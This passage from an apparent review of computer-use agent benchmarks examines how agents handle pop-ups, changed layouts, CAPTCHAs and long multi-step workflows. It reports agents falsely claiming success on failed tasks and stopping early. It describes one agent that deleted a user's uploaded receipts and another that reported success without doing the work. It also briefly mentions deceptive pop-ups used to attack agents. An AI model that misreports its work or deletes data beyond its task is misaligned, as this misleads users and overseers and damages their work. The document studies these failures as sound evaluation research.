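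Measuring the other two sources would require no new agent runs. A judge could choose among the five runs already made for each task. To measure the repairs, researchers could save each machine's final state and grade it with both the 2024 and the repaired checking programs, though this would miss the effect of any reworded instructions. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 22% in the new harness while Fable 5 did well in the old one, that would be strong evidence that the gain came from the models. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 50% in the new harness, the harness would account for much more of the gain.

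The older models may never have been trained on the tools in a 2026 harness. To make the comparison fair, researchers could give each combination of model and harness the same amount of tuning on separate practice tasks. The company would also have to keep its older models available. Open models such as Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL avoid that problem because anyone who has downloaded them can still run them.

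## How do agents cope with pop-ups, moved buttons and changing pages?

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested agents in a simulated software company with its own websites for code, chat and file sharing. The file-sharing site, which ran on ownCloud, showed a welcome pop-up that a person could close with one click. An agent that read web pages as text could get stuck on the pop-up and fail to reach the files, even if it knew what to do with them.

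Standard tests contain few surprises like this, partly by design. Hu and colleagues, for example, turn off automatic updates and notifications on their test machines so that the same actions always lead to the same result. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, but removes much of what interrupts people on ordinary computers. The table sorts common disturbances by how they can make an agent fail.

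| Disturbance | Example | How it can defeat an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up or permission request | A low-battery warning covers the page | The agent clicks on what lies underneath, or follows the pop-up and loses track of its task |
| Changed layout, wording or rules | A link now needs a double click | The agent relies on how such pages usually work |
| Slow or failed loading | A click has no effect | The agent assumes the click worked, or repeats it forever |
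| Change between screenshot and click | A new email pushes the list down a row | The agent clicks where the right item used to be |
| Unusual starting state | The menu is already open | The agent follows its usual plan, clicks the menu and closes it |
| Barrier against bots | The site shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out | The site won't let the agent continue |

A colleague's message that changes the task midway also interrupts an agent, but the message is part of the work, so the agent has to act on it.

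### Pop-ups and permission requests

In *D-GARA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same 152 tasks on Android phones with and without interruptions. The tasks used eight popular apps for purposes such as shopping, maps and video. The interruptions included battery warnings, lost connections, app crashes, update prompts and permission requests. For some interruptions, the agent's response determined what the phone did next. When a map app requested the phone's location, refusing closed the app, while accepting opened the settings screen, and the agent then had to find its way back.

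| Model | Undisturbed | Interrupted | Points lost | Share of score lost | Solved tasks that it solved again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 11.8 | 15% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 8.6 | 12% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 23.0 | 33% | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 11.2 | 22% | 48.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 32.9 | 55% | 39.6% |

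The last column is what Chen and colleagues call the robust success rate. If *B* is the set of tasks that a model solves undisturbed and *I* the set that it solves when interrupted, the rate is

RSR = |*B* ∩ *I*| / |*B*|

This measure makes interruptions look more harmful than they are. Gemini solved 122 tasks without interruptions and 104 with them, but only 90 tasks were in both groups. It therefore lost 32 tasks and gained 14 that it had failed when undisturbed. A battery warning is unlikely to have helped with those 14, so the gains and some of the losses probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. The net loss of 18 tasks is a better estimate of the damage. The damage is clear for AgentCPM, a small model trained for phone interfaces, which lost 55 tasks and gained five.

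Agents could simply dismiss many of the interruptions, for example by clicking a "Close" button beside "Install Now". Chen and colleagues also tried leaving only the harder option, so that the agent had to install the update and then return to its task. Removing the easier button cut Qwen's robust success rate from 96.2% to 41.3% and AgentCPM's from 82.4% to 9.3%. These small models had mostly learned to dismiss interruptions, and they often failed when they couldn't.

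Even after an agent deals with an interruption, it may be wrong about the state of its task. In one case, GPT-4o noticed that an app had crashed, reopened it and returned to the search page, but then pressed the search button without retyping the search term. Its history showed that it had already typed the term, but the crash had erased the text, and the search bar now held a suggestion from the app.

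*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on the desktop by adding nine disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Pop-ups cut the score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 24.2% to 10.3%. The model often clicked on the pop-ups even when the button it needed was fully visible. Subtitles and stray marks on the screen lowered the score only slightly, to 22.8% and 23.3%.

The results for general models in this test are less useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.2% without any disturbance, while the OSWorld team had measured 27.1% on the repaired test with a 15-step limit. Something in the set-up clearly didn't suit the model, and a score that low has little room to fall when disturbances are added. UI-TARS's undisturbed score is very close to the 24.5% the OSWorld team measured, which makes its losses more believable.

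Sun and colleagues raised UI-TARS's score with pop-ups to 21.5% by training it further on disturbed screens and adding an "onlooker", a second model that describes what changed after each step. The description helps an agent tell the effects of its own clicks from changes it did not cause. The training used 128 tasks from the same benchmark, so the gain would probably be smaller on new tasks.

Some pop-ups are designed to deceive agents. In experiments from 2024, agents often clicked on them, and instructions to ignore pop-ups helped little. Developers have since trained models to resist such attacks, with partial success. Resisting them takes a different skill from coping with ordinary pop-ups, and the two can conflict, because an agent that quickly closes every pop-up may be easy to fool with a fake "Close" button.

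### Moved buttons and changed rules

Older automation scripts often break when a button moves, because they replay clicks at fixed positions. A computer-use agent looks for the button again in each screenshot, so a new layout should cause it fewer problems. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten websites built for the study. Eight models attempted 149 tasks under seven conditions, using screenshots and the page's code, with a limit of 100 steps. The scores below are the average share of checkpoints that the eight models passed. The human participants, all graduate students in computer science, passed every checkpoint in every condition.

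| Condition | Agents' average score | Share of score lost | People's average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pages | 53.9% | – | 7.0 |
| Hidden and decoy elements in the page's code | 49.8% | 7% | 7.0 |
| Clicks and typing that fail 35% of the time | 46.1% | 14% | 10.3 |
| Resized, rotated and shifted elements | 45.8% | 15% | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 20% | 9.7 |
| Some single clicks replaced by double clicks, with a notice | 31.3% | 42% | 7.8 |
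| The same, without a notice | 26.2% | 51% | 7.7 |

Agents coped fairly well with altered layouts but badly when a button needed a double click and a single click only selected it. People worked this out almost at once and used less than one extra step on average. The agents used about 91 steps per task, compared with 62 on unaltered pages, and many reached the step limit while repeating clicks that did nothing.

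This condition may seem artificial because few websites ask for double clicks, but the agents still lost 42% of their score when a notice on the page told visitors what to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from the notice, rising from 28.9% without it to 39.4% and 39.0% respectively. GPT-5.2 rose from 23.4% to 29.0%. The agents also continued to report success on tasks they had failed, in the worst case claiming 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

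Scores were low even on clean pages. The agents averaged 62 steps on tasks that took people seven, and passed only about half of the checkpoints. Opus 4.5 scored 55.0% on clean pages here but completed about two-thirds of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified in Simular's framework. The harness used here may therefore have held the agents back, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores themselves.

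Changing the screen resolution affects grounding more directly. In Sun and colleagues' test, it cut UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score from 24.2% to 11.7% because the model's clicks missed their targets. Such errors can be hard to tell from a bad plan unless someone compares each intended target with where the click landed.

### Failed clicks and screens that change too fast

The people in Bai and colleagues' test seem to have handled unreliable pages by repeating whatever failed. If each action fails with probability *f* and a person repeats it until it works, a task of *n* actions should take

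*n* / (1 − *f*)

actions on average. With *n* = 7 and *f* = 0.35, that is 10.8, close to the 10.3 steps that people took. The agents' average rose by much less in relative terms, from 62 steps to 67. They may often have carried on as though a failed action had worked, although the 100-step limit also holds the average down.

Agents can also fail when the action works but the screen has changed. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that most agents choose an action from a screenshot taken before or at the start of their reasoning. An action that was right for that screenshot can therefore be out of date by the time the harness carries it out. Suppose an agent decides to delete the second email in an inbox. If a new message arrives while the model is reasoning, the chosen email moves to third place and the click lands on a different one, even though the model understood the task and located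 the right email, and the harness clicked exactly the position it was given.

The risk grows with the time between screenshot and click. If changes arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, the chance of at least one during a gap of *t* seconds is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

If a page changes once a minute on average and the agent acts ten seconds after taking a screenshot, the chance of a change during that gap is about 15% per step. Over 30 such steps, at least one change during a gap is almost certain, though most changes will not affect the item the agent is about to click. Slower reasoning and batches of actions both lengthen the gap. A harness could reduce the risk by taking another screenshot just before the click and stopping if the target has moved.

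Agents also miss things that appear and vanish between two screenshots. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, built 149 desktop tasks around such events. The tasks fall into four groups:

- sudden warnings and errors that the agent must deal with before continuing;
- tasks that depend on something recent, such as the last setting used;
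- lists whose order changes, such as inboxes and search results;
- actions that depend on a brief cue in a text, picture, video or subtitle.

In one example, a login page briefly shows a "Cache Error" message, and the remedy is to click "Refresh". An agent that sees only the screenshots before and after the message keeps clicking "Login". A better model would not necessarily help, because the message is missing from its input. Most other tests of this kind keep the disturbance on the screen until the agent responds, so they don't measure this weakness.

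Liu and colleagues' remedy is to record the screen continuously. Their software groups similar frames, has a model describe one frame from each group, and passes on the frames that seem relevant to the task. They report that this helps considerably on their own tasks and has little effect on ordinary ones. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) proposes a filter that needs less computation and runs between the agent's steps. It takes under a millisecond to check each frame for changed pixels, then about seven milliseconds to analyse a changed frame with a small image model. It also captures sound, which screenshots omit.

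### Tasks that are already under way

People often ask for help halfway through a job, with a menu open or a form half filled in. *WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes 111 tasks in ten programs and websites, mostly on Windows, and changes their starting states to create 500 variants. Some variants start with an unrelated tab or menu open, and others with the first few steps already done. The goal stays the same, and a person checked that each variant was still possible.

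Zhao and colleagues report their results by type of software, and the totals below combine them. Their own framework, WorldGUI-Agent, checks the plan, each step and each action. The human results come from four experts who had watched a short instructional video once, and the framework had a transcript of the same video.

| Agent | Standard start | Altered start | Points lost | Share of score lost |
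|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.6 | 58% |
| Agent S2 with Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.0% | 31.8% | 13.2 | 29% |
| WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-4o | 43.2% | 22.2% | 21.0 | 49% |
| WorldGUI-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 31.0% | 27.6 | 47% |
| WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 41.0% | 26.6 | 39% |
| People | 91.9% | 83.8% | 8.1 | 9% |

Some of the drop in the agents' performance is to be expected, because some variants require extra work. GPT-5.1 had its lowest completion rate on those, at 34.1%. Having some of the work already done should make a task easier, but it seems to have made tasks harder for GPT-5.1, which completed 52.1% of those variants, compared with 67.6% from the standard start. This comparison is rough because the mix of tasks differs between the groups.

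Zhao and colleagues' examples suggest why. Agents often failed to recognise that an earlier step was complete, or lost track of a button when an open menu covered it. Their framework checks each planned step against the current screen, then carries it out, skips it or rewrites it. With GPT-4o, removing this check lowered the overall score from 26.0% to 19.8%. Scores fell for both standard and altered starts, which suggests that checking the screen helps agents even when nobody has altered it.

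### Do newer models lose less?

How well agents seem to cope depends on whether the loss is measured in absolute or relative terms. If an agent completes a share *p* of tasks undisturbed, and a disturbance ruins a share *q* of the attempts that would have succeeded, its disturbed score is *p*(1 − *q*). The absolute loss is *pq* and the relative loss is *q*. If *q* stays at 40% while *p* rises from 20% to 80%, the absolute loss grows from 8 points to 32, although the agent is no more fragile. The relative loss is therefore the better measure of fragility, though a user will care more about the disturbed score itself.

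Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in the same framework. When tasks began from altered starting points, GPT-5.1 lost more points than GPT-4o (26.6 against 21.0) but a smaller share of its score (39% against 49%). If it had lost the same share as GPT-4o, it would have scored 34.7% on those tasks instead of 41.0%. The test had only 111 standard tasks, so chance could explain a difference of that size.

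Bai and colleagues, by contrast, found that newer and stronger models were not reliably more robust on the websites they tested. Averaged over the six disturbed conditions, OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) lost 13.2 points, or 22% of its score on clean pages, while GPT-5.2 (December 2025) lost 16.1 points, or 29%. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the smallest share of any model, 20%, but it also had the lowest score on clean pages.

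The newest models in these comparisons date from late 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that scored above 80% on OSWorld-Verified in 2026. In NVIDIA's test, Claude Opus 5 did almost as well on unfamiliar desktops as it did overall, while MiniMax M3 did far worse. This suggests that at least one frontier model can handle a new layout with little trouble. But the test did not compare the same tasks with and without a change, and it was not about pop-ups or failed clicks. Repeating Bai and colleagues' experiment with Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra would give much better evidence.

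When Zhao and colleagues altered the starting state, people lost 9% of their score and GPT-5.1 lost about four times that share. People lost nothing in Bai and colleagues' conditions. Chen and colleagues did not test people, but phone users deal with the same kinds of interruptions every day.

### Does the operating system matter?

OSWorld runs on Linux, which accounted for only 3.16% of desktop web traffic in March 2026, compared with 60.8% for Windows, according to StatCounter figures quoted in *OS-Omni* (2026). *OS-Omni*, a benchmark from a team led by Hui Shen, Yunta Hsieh and Jianing Ma, covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Agents work from screenshots alone on all six, and the benchmark checks whether the final state of the machine matches the goal. In some workflows, an agent prepares a file or finds information on one device and uses it on another.

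Ellis, in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, dates the study to 27 November 2026 and reports significant gaps between agents and people in robustness across platforms, but gives no scores. Even with scores, it would take some care to separate the effect of the platform from that of the tasks, because phones and desktop computers have different apps. In the first version, the web tasks run in Chrome or Chromium on Ubuntu, so the web category is not a fully separate platform.

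Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-5.1, from standard starts, completed 85.7% of web tasks but only 62.5% of tasks in Windows settings and folders. Human difficulty doesn't explain the gap, since people completed 95.2% of the web tasks and all of the Windows tasks. More practice with websites during training may explain it, but the gap is uncertain because the test had only 21 web tasks and 24 Windows tasks.

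### When a site refuses automated visitors

*BrowserArena* (2025) tests agents on live websites and, from people's comments on individual steps, identifies three prominent sources of failure, including CAPTCHAs and pop-up banners. An agent can dismiss a banner by finding its button and clicking it, so failure there shows a lack of skill. But site owners use CAPTCHAs to keep programs out, and some also block visitors whose behaviour or network address looks automated. An agent stopped by these measures may be able to do the task, and a better model might still be blocked.

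Sun and colleagues added a login page that asked for a password the agent did not have. UI-TARS-1.5-7B kept trying to continue, and its score fell from 24.2% to 10.5%. Their onlooker brought the score back to 20.2%, largely by recognising the problem and asking for a reset of the test machine. On a real website, a reset would not supply the missing password.

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on seven kinds of anomaly, including login pages and CAPTCHAs, and gave them two extra actions for handling these, waiting and asking a person for help. The best model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 21.6% of 302 ordinary tasks but 4.7% of 197 tasks with an anomaly. When a login page appeared on the Chinese classifieds site 58.com, the model clicked the link to 58.com again, which would have returned it to the login page endlessly.

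The ordinary and abnormal task sets contained different tasks, so the drop from 21.6% to 4.7% can't be attributed to the anomalies alone. The agents also worked from recorded screenshots and had to match every action and click in a single recorded solution, so an agent that closed a pop-up in another reasonable way would have failed. GPT-4o scored close to zero on both sets because it could rarely locate the right element. The anomalies had little effect on its choice of action, which was 55.1% accurate on the abnormal tasks and 56.3% on the ordinary ones.

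Most tests remove barriers. When building Online-Mind2Web, for example, Xue and colleagues left out sites that block automated visitors. This measures skill more cleanly but overstates how much an agent can do on the open web. If a test keeps the barriers but scores only completed tasks, an agent that stops to ask for the password gets the same score as one that keeps clicking without making progress until its budget runs out. Developers could instead report how many tasks the agent completed, how many it handed back to the user for a good reason, and how many it failed.

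A fair comparison with humans would also need to account for differences in access. People browsing at home usually have saved passwords, a phone that can receive login codes, and a network address that doesn't look suspicious. To separate skill from access, testers would have to put people on the same fresh virtual machines as the agents and record how often sites blocked them too.

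## Why do agents that pass short tasks fail at long ones?

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*, which require the same kinds of clicks, keystrokes and scripts. Long tasks may give an agent more chances to make mistakes. They may also require skills that short tasks rarely test, such as applying a rule read 200 steps earlier or noticing that a message has changed it. If the number of chances is the only problem, making each step slightly more reliable should fix it. Otherwise, agents also need better memory, more checking and more willingness to ask questions.

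### What does the long test ask for?

The 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the old tasks, and about 70% take more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow, compared with about 30 per task on the old test. The researchers wanted workflows whose steps depend on one another, so they rejected tasks that were long only because they repeated an operation or combined unrelated jobs. The average workflow involves 2.44 programs or services, compared with 1.35 for the old tasks. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, and two people completed each one from start to finish as a check.

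To keep conditions stable, XLANG Lab built its own versions of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. Testers can control what each site contains at the start and send the agent new messages while it works. Ten workflows change midway through such messages. In six workflows, which may overlap with those ten, the agent has to notice a problem and ask the user about it. A language model plays the user and answers only from facts supplied for that task. Agents couldn't ask the user questions on the original OSWorld, as Mengqi Yuan explained in her talk on *OSWorld 2.0*.

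Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints, which carry different weights. Entering a name correctly might earn a little credit, while getting the detail the whole task depends on right earns much more. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model's judgments account for 11.53% of the total credit. All the checks apply to the machine's final state, so an agent that gets an early part wrong can still earn credit for later ones.

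### One expense claim

*OSWorld 2.0* traces a 493-step attempt at a workflow in which a user wants to be reimbursed for the costs of attending the NeurIPS conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The agent must follow the reimbursement guideline, fill in a claim, attach evidence and submit it. The request includes no amounts, account codes or employee number.

| Step | Program | What the agent found or did |
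|---|---|---|
| 9 | Word processor | Read the account code for each type of expense and the rules on attachments |
| 97 and 102 | Email | Opened two Airbnb receipts, for $1,230.62 and $2,353.99 |
| 139 | Expense portal | Opened an old claim to find the employee number and cost centre |
| 249 | Bank | Found the four matching travel charges |
| 274 | Command line | Ran a script that built three documents of evidence |
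| 290 | Expense portal | Began the new claim |
| 492 | Expense portal | Submitted it with five expense lines |

The agent could go wrong at almost any of these points. The second receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in tax before the total. The employee number appears only in the old claim. An email arrives midway and changes one of the facts. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user.

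This attempt earned 76% of the credit, but it scores zero under binary completion. The researchers attribute the loss to errors in the location for the daily allowance and a few missing image attachments. Neither part required a difficult operation, but the agent read the guideline at step 9 and did not start the form until step 290. By then, the page had probably dropped out of the screenshots it could still see. The agent could have reopened the guideline and checked the finished claim against it before pressing "Submit".

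### Which mistakes recur?

Agents often drop requirements stated in the instruction, such as a file format or a naming rule. They also lose facts they found themselves. Yuan said that agents commonly get the hardest part of a workflow right and then enter a wrong number, because they read the correct one near the start and have lost it by step 300. The researchers suspect that agents keep such facts only in a compressed form of their earlier reasoning.

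Agents can miss updates that arrive while they work. In one purchase-order workflow, a manager posts spending rules in the team chat, and the agent must decide which requests to enter in a workbook. During the task, the manager allows an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed a late approval for Salesforce software. MiniMax M3 found some of the corrections but also recorded rejected requests and changed a protected row.

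Other agents guess when they should ask. In one visa application task, a student's bank certificate showed $12,000, but the programme required $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for a new certificate and checked it before submitting. It then lost some credit because of a fault in the scoring program.

To see how common each problem was, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label all 108 attempts by each of four models, including GPT-5.5 itself. People then verified the labels. One attempt can have several labels.

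| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped or claimed success too early | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Drifted from the plan or instruction | 48% | 54% | 42% | 82% |
| Misread the screen | 20% | 46% | 53% | 61% |
| Ran out of steps or time | 1% | 24% | 12% | 31% |
| Possible fault in the scoring or set-up | 43% | 40% | 43% | 31% |

The most common problem in the table is that agents left work undone or didn't check the result enough. GPT-5.5 did one or the other in 90 attempts but ran out of steps or time in only one attempt. Agents misread screens more often than the paper's summary suggests. The summary concludes that agents are not failing at basic control of the interface, which fits GPT-5.5 much better than the other three models.

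The last row means some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. The label is a judgment that the scoring or the environment plausibly contributed, so 40% of the attempts didn't necessarily deserve a higher score. But later repairs to the tasks and grading raised scores by several points.

The researchers also conclude that agents are weakest at recovering and keeping track of hidden state, meaning facts that the instruction doesn't supply directly. They based this on judging whether the agent in each attempt met a given difficulty and failed because of it. The raw completion rates don't show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 completed 14.0% of the 43 workflows that require it to infer unstated information, about the same as its 13.0% overall. It completed 20.5% of workflows with conflicting sources, such as one where the seating chart and the page's code show different concert seats as adjacent.

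The researchers warn that raw rates can mislead, because an agent may fail such a workflow for an unrelated reason or find a way around the difficulty. Even so, if hidden state were the main reason agents fail, I would expect it to lower completion rates noticeably. The case studies are good evidence that agents lose track of facts, but weaker evidence that this explains most failures.

### Does completion fall with length?

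Two annotators estimated how long each workflow would take a person. The table groups the workflows by these estimates and shows binary completion for the same four models.

| Time for a person | Workflows | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
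| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Completion clearly falls as workflows get longer, and no model tested finished any of the 17 longest. But an agent with a 10% chance of finishing each one would still fail all 17 about one time in six, so this result doesn't establish a hard limit. The newer agents that complete over 40% of the workflows may well have finished some of these 17.

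The low scores in the top row are more surprising. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified but only 24.0% on the workflows that take people less than 45 minutes. On workflows of 90 to 137 minutes, it scored only about seven points lower still. Most of the drop therefore comes between the two tests, which differ not only in task length but also in how many programs the tasks involve, how messy the documents are and how strict the scoring is.

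The time people take also understates how long the easier workflows are for agents. On workflows that people can finish in under 30 minutes, the models averaged more than 150 steps about four-fifths of the time. Some of these workflows are hard for reasons other than length, such as a pop-up that keeps moving.

### Could small risks add up to the gap?

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, that its errors are independent, and that any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task of *n* steps is then

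*S*(*n*) = *pⁿ*

If Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified reflects tasks of 30 steps, its chance of success at each step, *p*, is 0.835^(1/30), or about 99.4%. At that rate, it would complete 0.835^(318/30), or about 15%, of 318-step tasks. It actually completed 20.6%, so a failure risk of about 0.6% per step seems able to account for the whole gap between the two scores.

The agreement is weaker than it looks because the 318 calls are Opus 4.7's average. The table repeats the calculation using each model's own short-task score and average number of calls on the long workflows, assuming 30 steps per short task for every model.

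| Model | Short-task score | Calls per long workflow | Predicted completion | Actual completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 83.5% | 190.5 | 31.8% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 83.5% | 481.8 | 5.5% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 78.7% | 149.8 | 30.2% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2.6, single actions | 73.1% | 179.3 | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 72.1% | 253.3 | 6.3% | 8.3% |
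| MiniMax M3, single actions | 75.2% | 326.7 | 4.5% | 4.6% |

The prediction is almost exact for M3 and close for Sonnet 4.6, but more than twice too high for GPT-5.5 and three times too high for Kimi. The two predictions for Opus 4.8 are very different even though its results were similar, because batching more than doubled its calls. Because the model counts calls, it also predicts better results for an agent that gives up early. It assigns a low risk of failure to GPT-5.5's short runs, but many of them were short because the agent stopped before the work was done.

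The predicted completion rate also depends on the assumption that every workflow has the average length of 318 steps. If half took 118 steps and half took 518, the average would be the same, but a 99.4% success rate per step would predict 49% completion on the shorter half and 4% on the longer half, for an overall rate of about 27% instead of 15%.

Failures on short tasks also seem to be concentrated in certain tasks rather than spread evenly across steps. GPT-6 Astra solved most of its OSWorld tasks on every run and never solved a few, and Epoch AI thought that about a tenth of the tasks had serious errors. If a tenth are impossible to pass, an agent that scores 83.5% has completed 92.8% of the workable ones. Its success rate per step would then be 99.75%, and its predicted success rate on a 318-step task would rise from 15% to 45%.

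The checkpoints provide a separate test of whether failures are independent. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with that probability, it would have completed about one workflow in 11 million. It actually completed one in five, so successes must cluster, with some workflows going right throughout and others going wrong in many places. On the workflows it failed, Opus 4.8 averaged only about 43% of the credit, so most of its failures were probably not near misses like the expense claim.

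Stanford's AIMS Lab fitted a model to 1,835 individual *OSWorld 2.0* results that lets workflows differ in difficulty:

*P*(success) = σ(θ − *z* + *c*)

Here θ is the agent's ability, *z* is the workflow's difficulty and *c* adjusts for the test conditions. On results not used to fit it, the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. The choice of workflow therefore matters a great deal, but the 94% figure may overstate the model's accuracy. Because the results come from only eight agents under 21 conditions, the fitted data often included the same agent's other runs on the same workflow. The difficulty *z* also combines length with everything else that makes a workflow hard.

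Claude Opus 5's results show why long-task success is hard to predict from short-task scores. Its verified score on the short test was 83.4%, almost identical to Opus 4.8's, but Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists it at 44.33% on the long workflows, more than twice Opus 4.8's rate. The compounding model would predict nearly the same long-task success rate for both agents if they took the same number of steps.

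Differences in set-up may explain some of that lead, but even Opus 5's lower score on the same leaderboard, 31.43%, is about 11 points ahead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* also claims that the model's pass rate on Zapier AutomationBench, a test of complete business tasks, is about 1.5 times that of the next-best model at the same cost. The short test no longer seems to measure improvements that matter a lot on longer tasks.

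### Is it length, or dependence between steps?

Comparing OSWorld with its successor can't answer this, because the longer workflows also contain more dependencies. Repetitive work offers a better test, since its length can grow while each part stays much the same. Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Marathon*, collected 100 tasks in which an agent processes a pile of similar items, such as receipts for an expense report or exam papers to grade. Each task has the form

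*M* = {*m*_pre, *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*_N, *m*_post}

where *m*_pre prepares the form, each *mᵢ* deals with one item, and *m*_post finishes the job, for example by completing a summary and emailing the result. People need roughly 50 to 200 steps per task. The researchers scored individual fields, whole items and whole tasks.

| Agent | Fields correct | Items correct | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
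| GPT-5.4, all tasks | 68.3% | 51.4% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4, tasks of up to 100 human steps | 70.1% | 54.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4, tasks of 100 to 200 human steps | 66.5% | 47.9% | 6.8% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 33.5% | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| People | 88.4% | 80.5% | 82.6% |

GPT-5.4 filled in fields almost as accurately on longer tasks as on shorter ones, but completed fewer than half as many of the longer ones. This is what one would expect if longer tasks had more parts but each part was about as hard. Length alone therefore causes some failures, at least when one wrong item fails the whole task.

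However, errors were not independent. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 51.4% chance of getting each item right, it would complete only 3.6% of tasks with five items, but it completed 11.5% of all tasks. People's errors were evidently even more concentrated in the same tasks. They completed 82.6% of tasks, slightly more than their score for items. A task can't be easier than all its parts, so the two averages must weight the tasks differently.

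Dependence between items can help or hurt an agent. An agent that can use the form is likely to enter every receipt correctly, so it completes a larger share of tasks than it would if errors were independent and its accuracy per item were the same. But the items share one form and one set of files, so an early mistake can make later items harder. An amount in the wrong row may displace the next one, and any wrong amount makes the total wrong.

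Wu and colleagues tried to shorten each agent's run by having one agent plan the task and give each item to a fresh agent. With this split, the share of correct items fell from 25.3% to 16.0% for Agent S2.5 with GPT-5, which suggests that long runs were not the main obstacle.

In one expense report, the first four agents entered their receipts correctly. The fifth wrongly decided that the uploaded receipts were mistakes, deleted them, looked for its file in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth, which had no information about these errors, found the numbers already filled in, assumed its only job was to upload a receipt, and reported success. Each agent had a short task, but one agent's errors affected the next because they shared a form.

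The experiment shows that a chain of short tasks is harder than the same tasks done separately, even when no agent has much to remember. It doesn't isolate the effect of each task depending on earlier ones, because splitting the work also left each agent without knowledge of what had happened before. A better handover might have avoided some of the losses.

Not knowing the procedure seems to have mattered at least as much. The researchers recorded a person doing a few items and let the agent look up the relevant part of the recording at each step. With this help, Agent S2.5's share of correct items rose from 25.3% to 41.2%, though the tasks were no shorter. GPT-5.4 also did worse when it had to combine information from more programs, getting 69.0% of items right in tasks with two programs, 34.7% with three and 31.6% with four. The kinds of work differ between these groups, so the number of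 programs may not be the only cause.

Agents also stopped too early, as they did in OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.4 had five supporting files to enter in an insurance form, entered two, and moved on to the covering email. It then put the subject in the address field, left out the attachments and never sent the message. The formula for compounding risk doesn't account for this kind of failure, because it covers mistakes made while carrying out a step, and the agent never opened the third file.

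Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 test of long professional tasks, shows that clicking and reading screens can't be the whole difficulty. Agents can use the command line, files, code and program interfaces, and according to *OSWorld 2.0*, only 34% of the public tasks have graphical software as their main tool. Yet the best agents still fail most of the tasks. An earlier edition of Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page gives the top pass rate as 38.2%, by Claude Opus 5.5, and the later edition gives 46.9%, by Claude Fable 5.2, on version 1.1 of the exam. But these pass rates don't separate the effect of a task's length from that of the expertise it demands, so they are little help in judging which causes more of the failures.

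OS-Marathon's format would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could give an agent the same kind of receipt in batches of 2, 5, 10 and 20, with either a separate form for each receipt or one shared form. If only length matters, accuracy per receipt should stay the same in both versions while the share of perfect batches falls as batches grow. If errors spread through the form, accuracy should fall for later receipts only in the shared version. If the agent stops early, it would leave some receipts unopened, and testers could count these separately from receipts it entered wrongly.

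## Can agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake, but a mistake ruins the task only if the agent leaves it uncorrected. In one attempt that Hu and colleagues recorded, EvoCUA-32B had to order a trophy for every award category in a document. The document listed ten categories, but the agent counted nine, set the quantity to nine and placed the order. To put this right, it would have had to do four things:

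1. detect the error, for example by comparing the order with the document;
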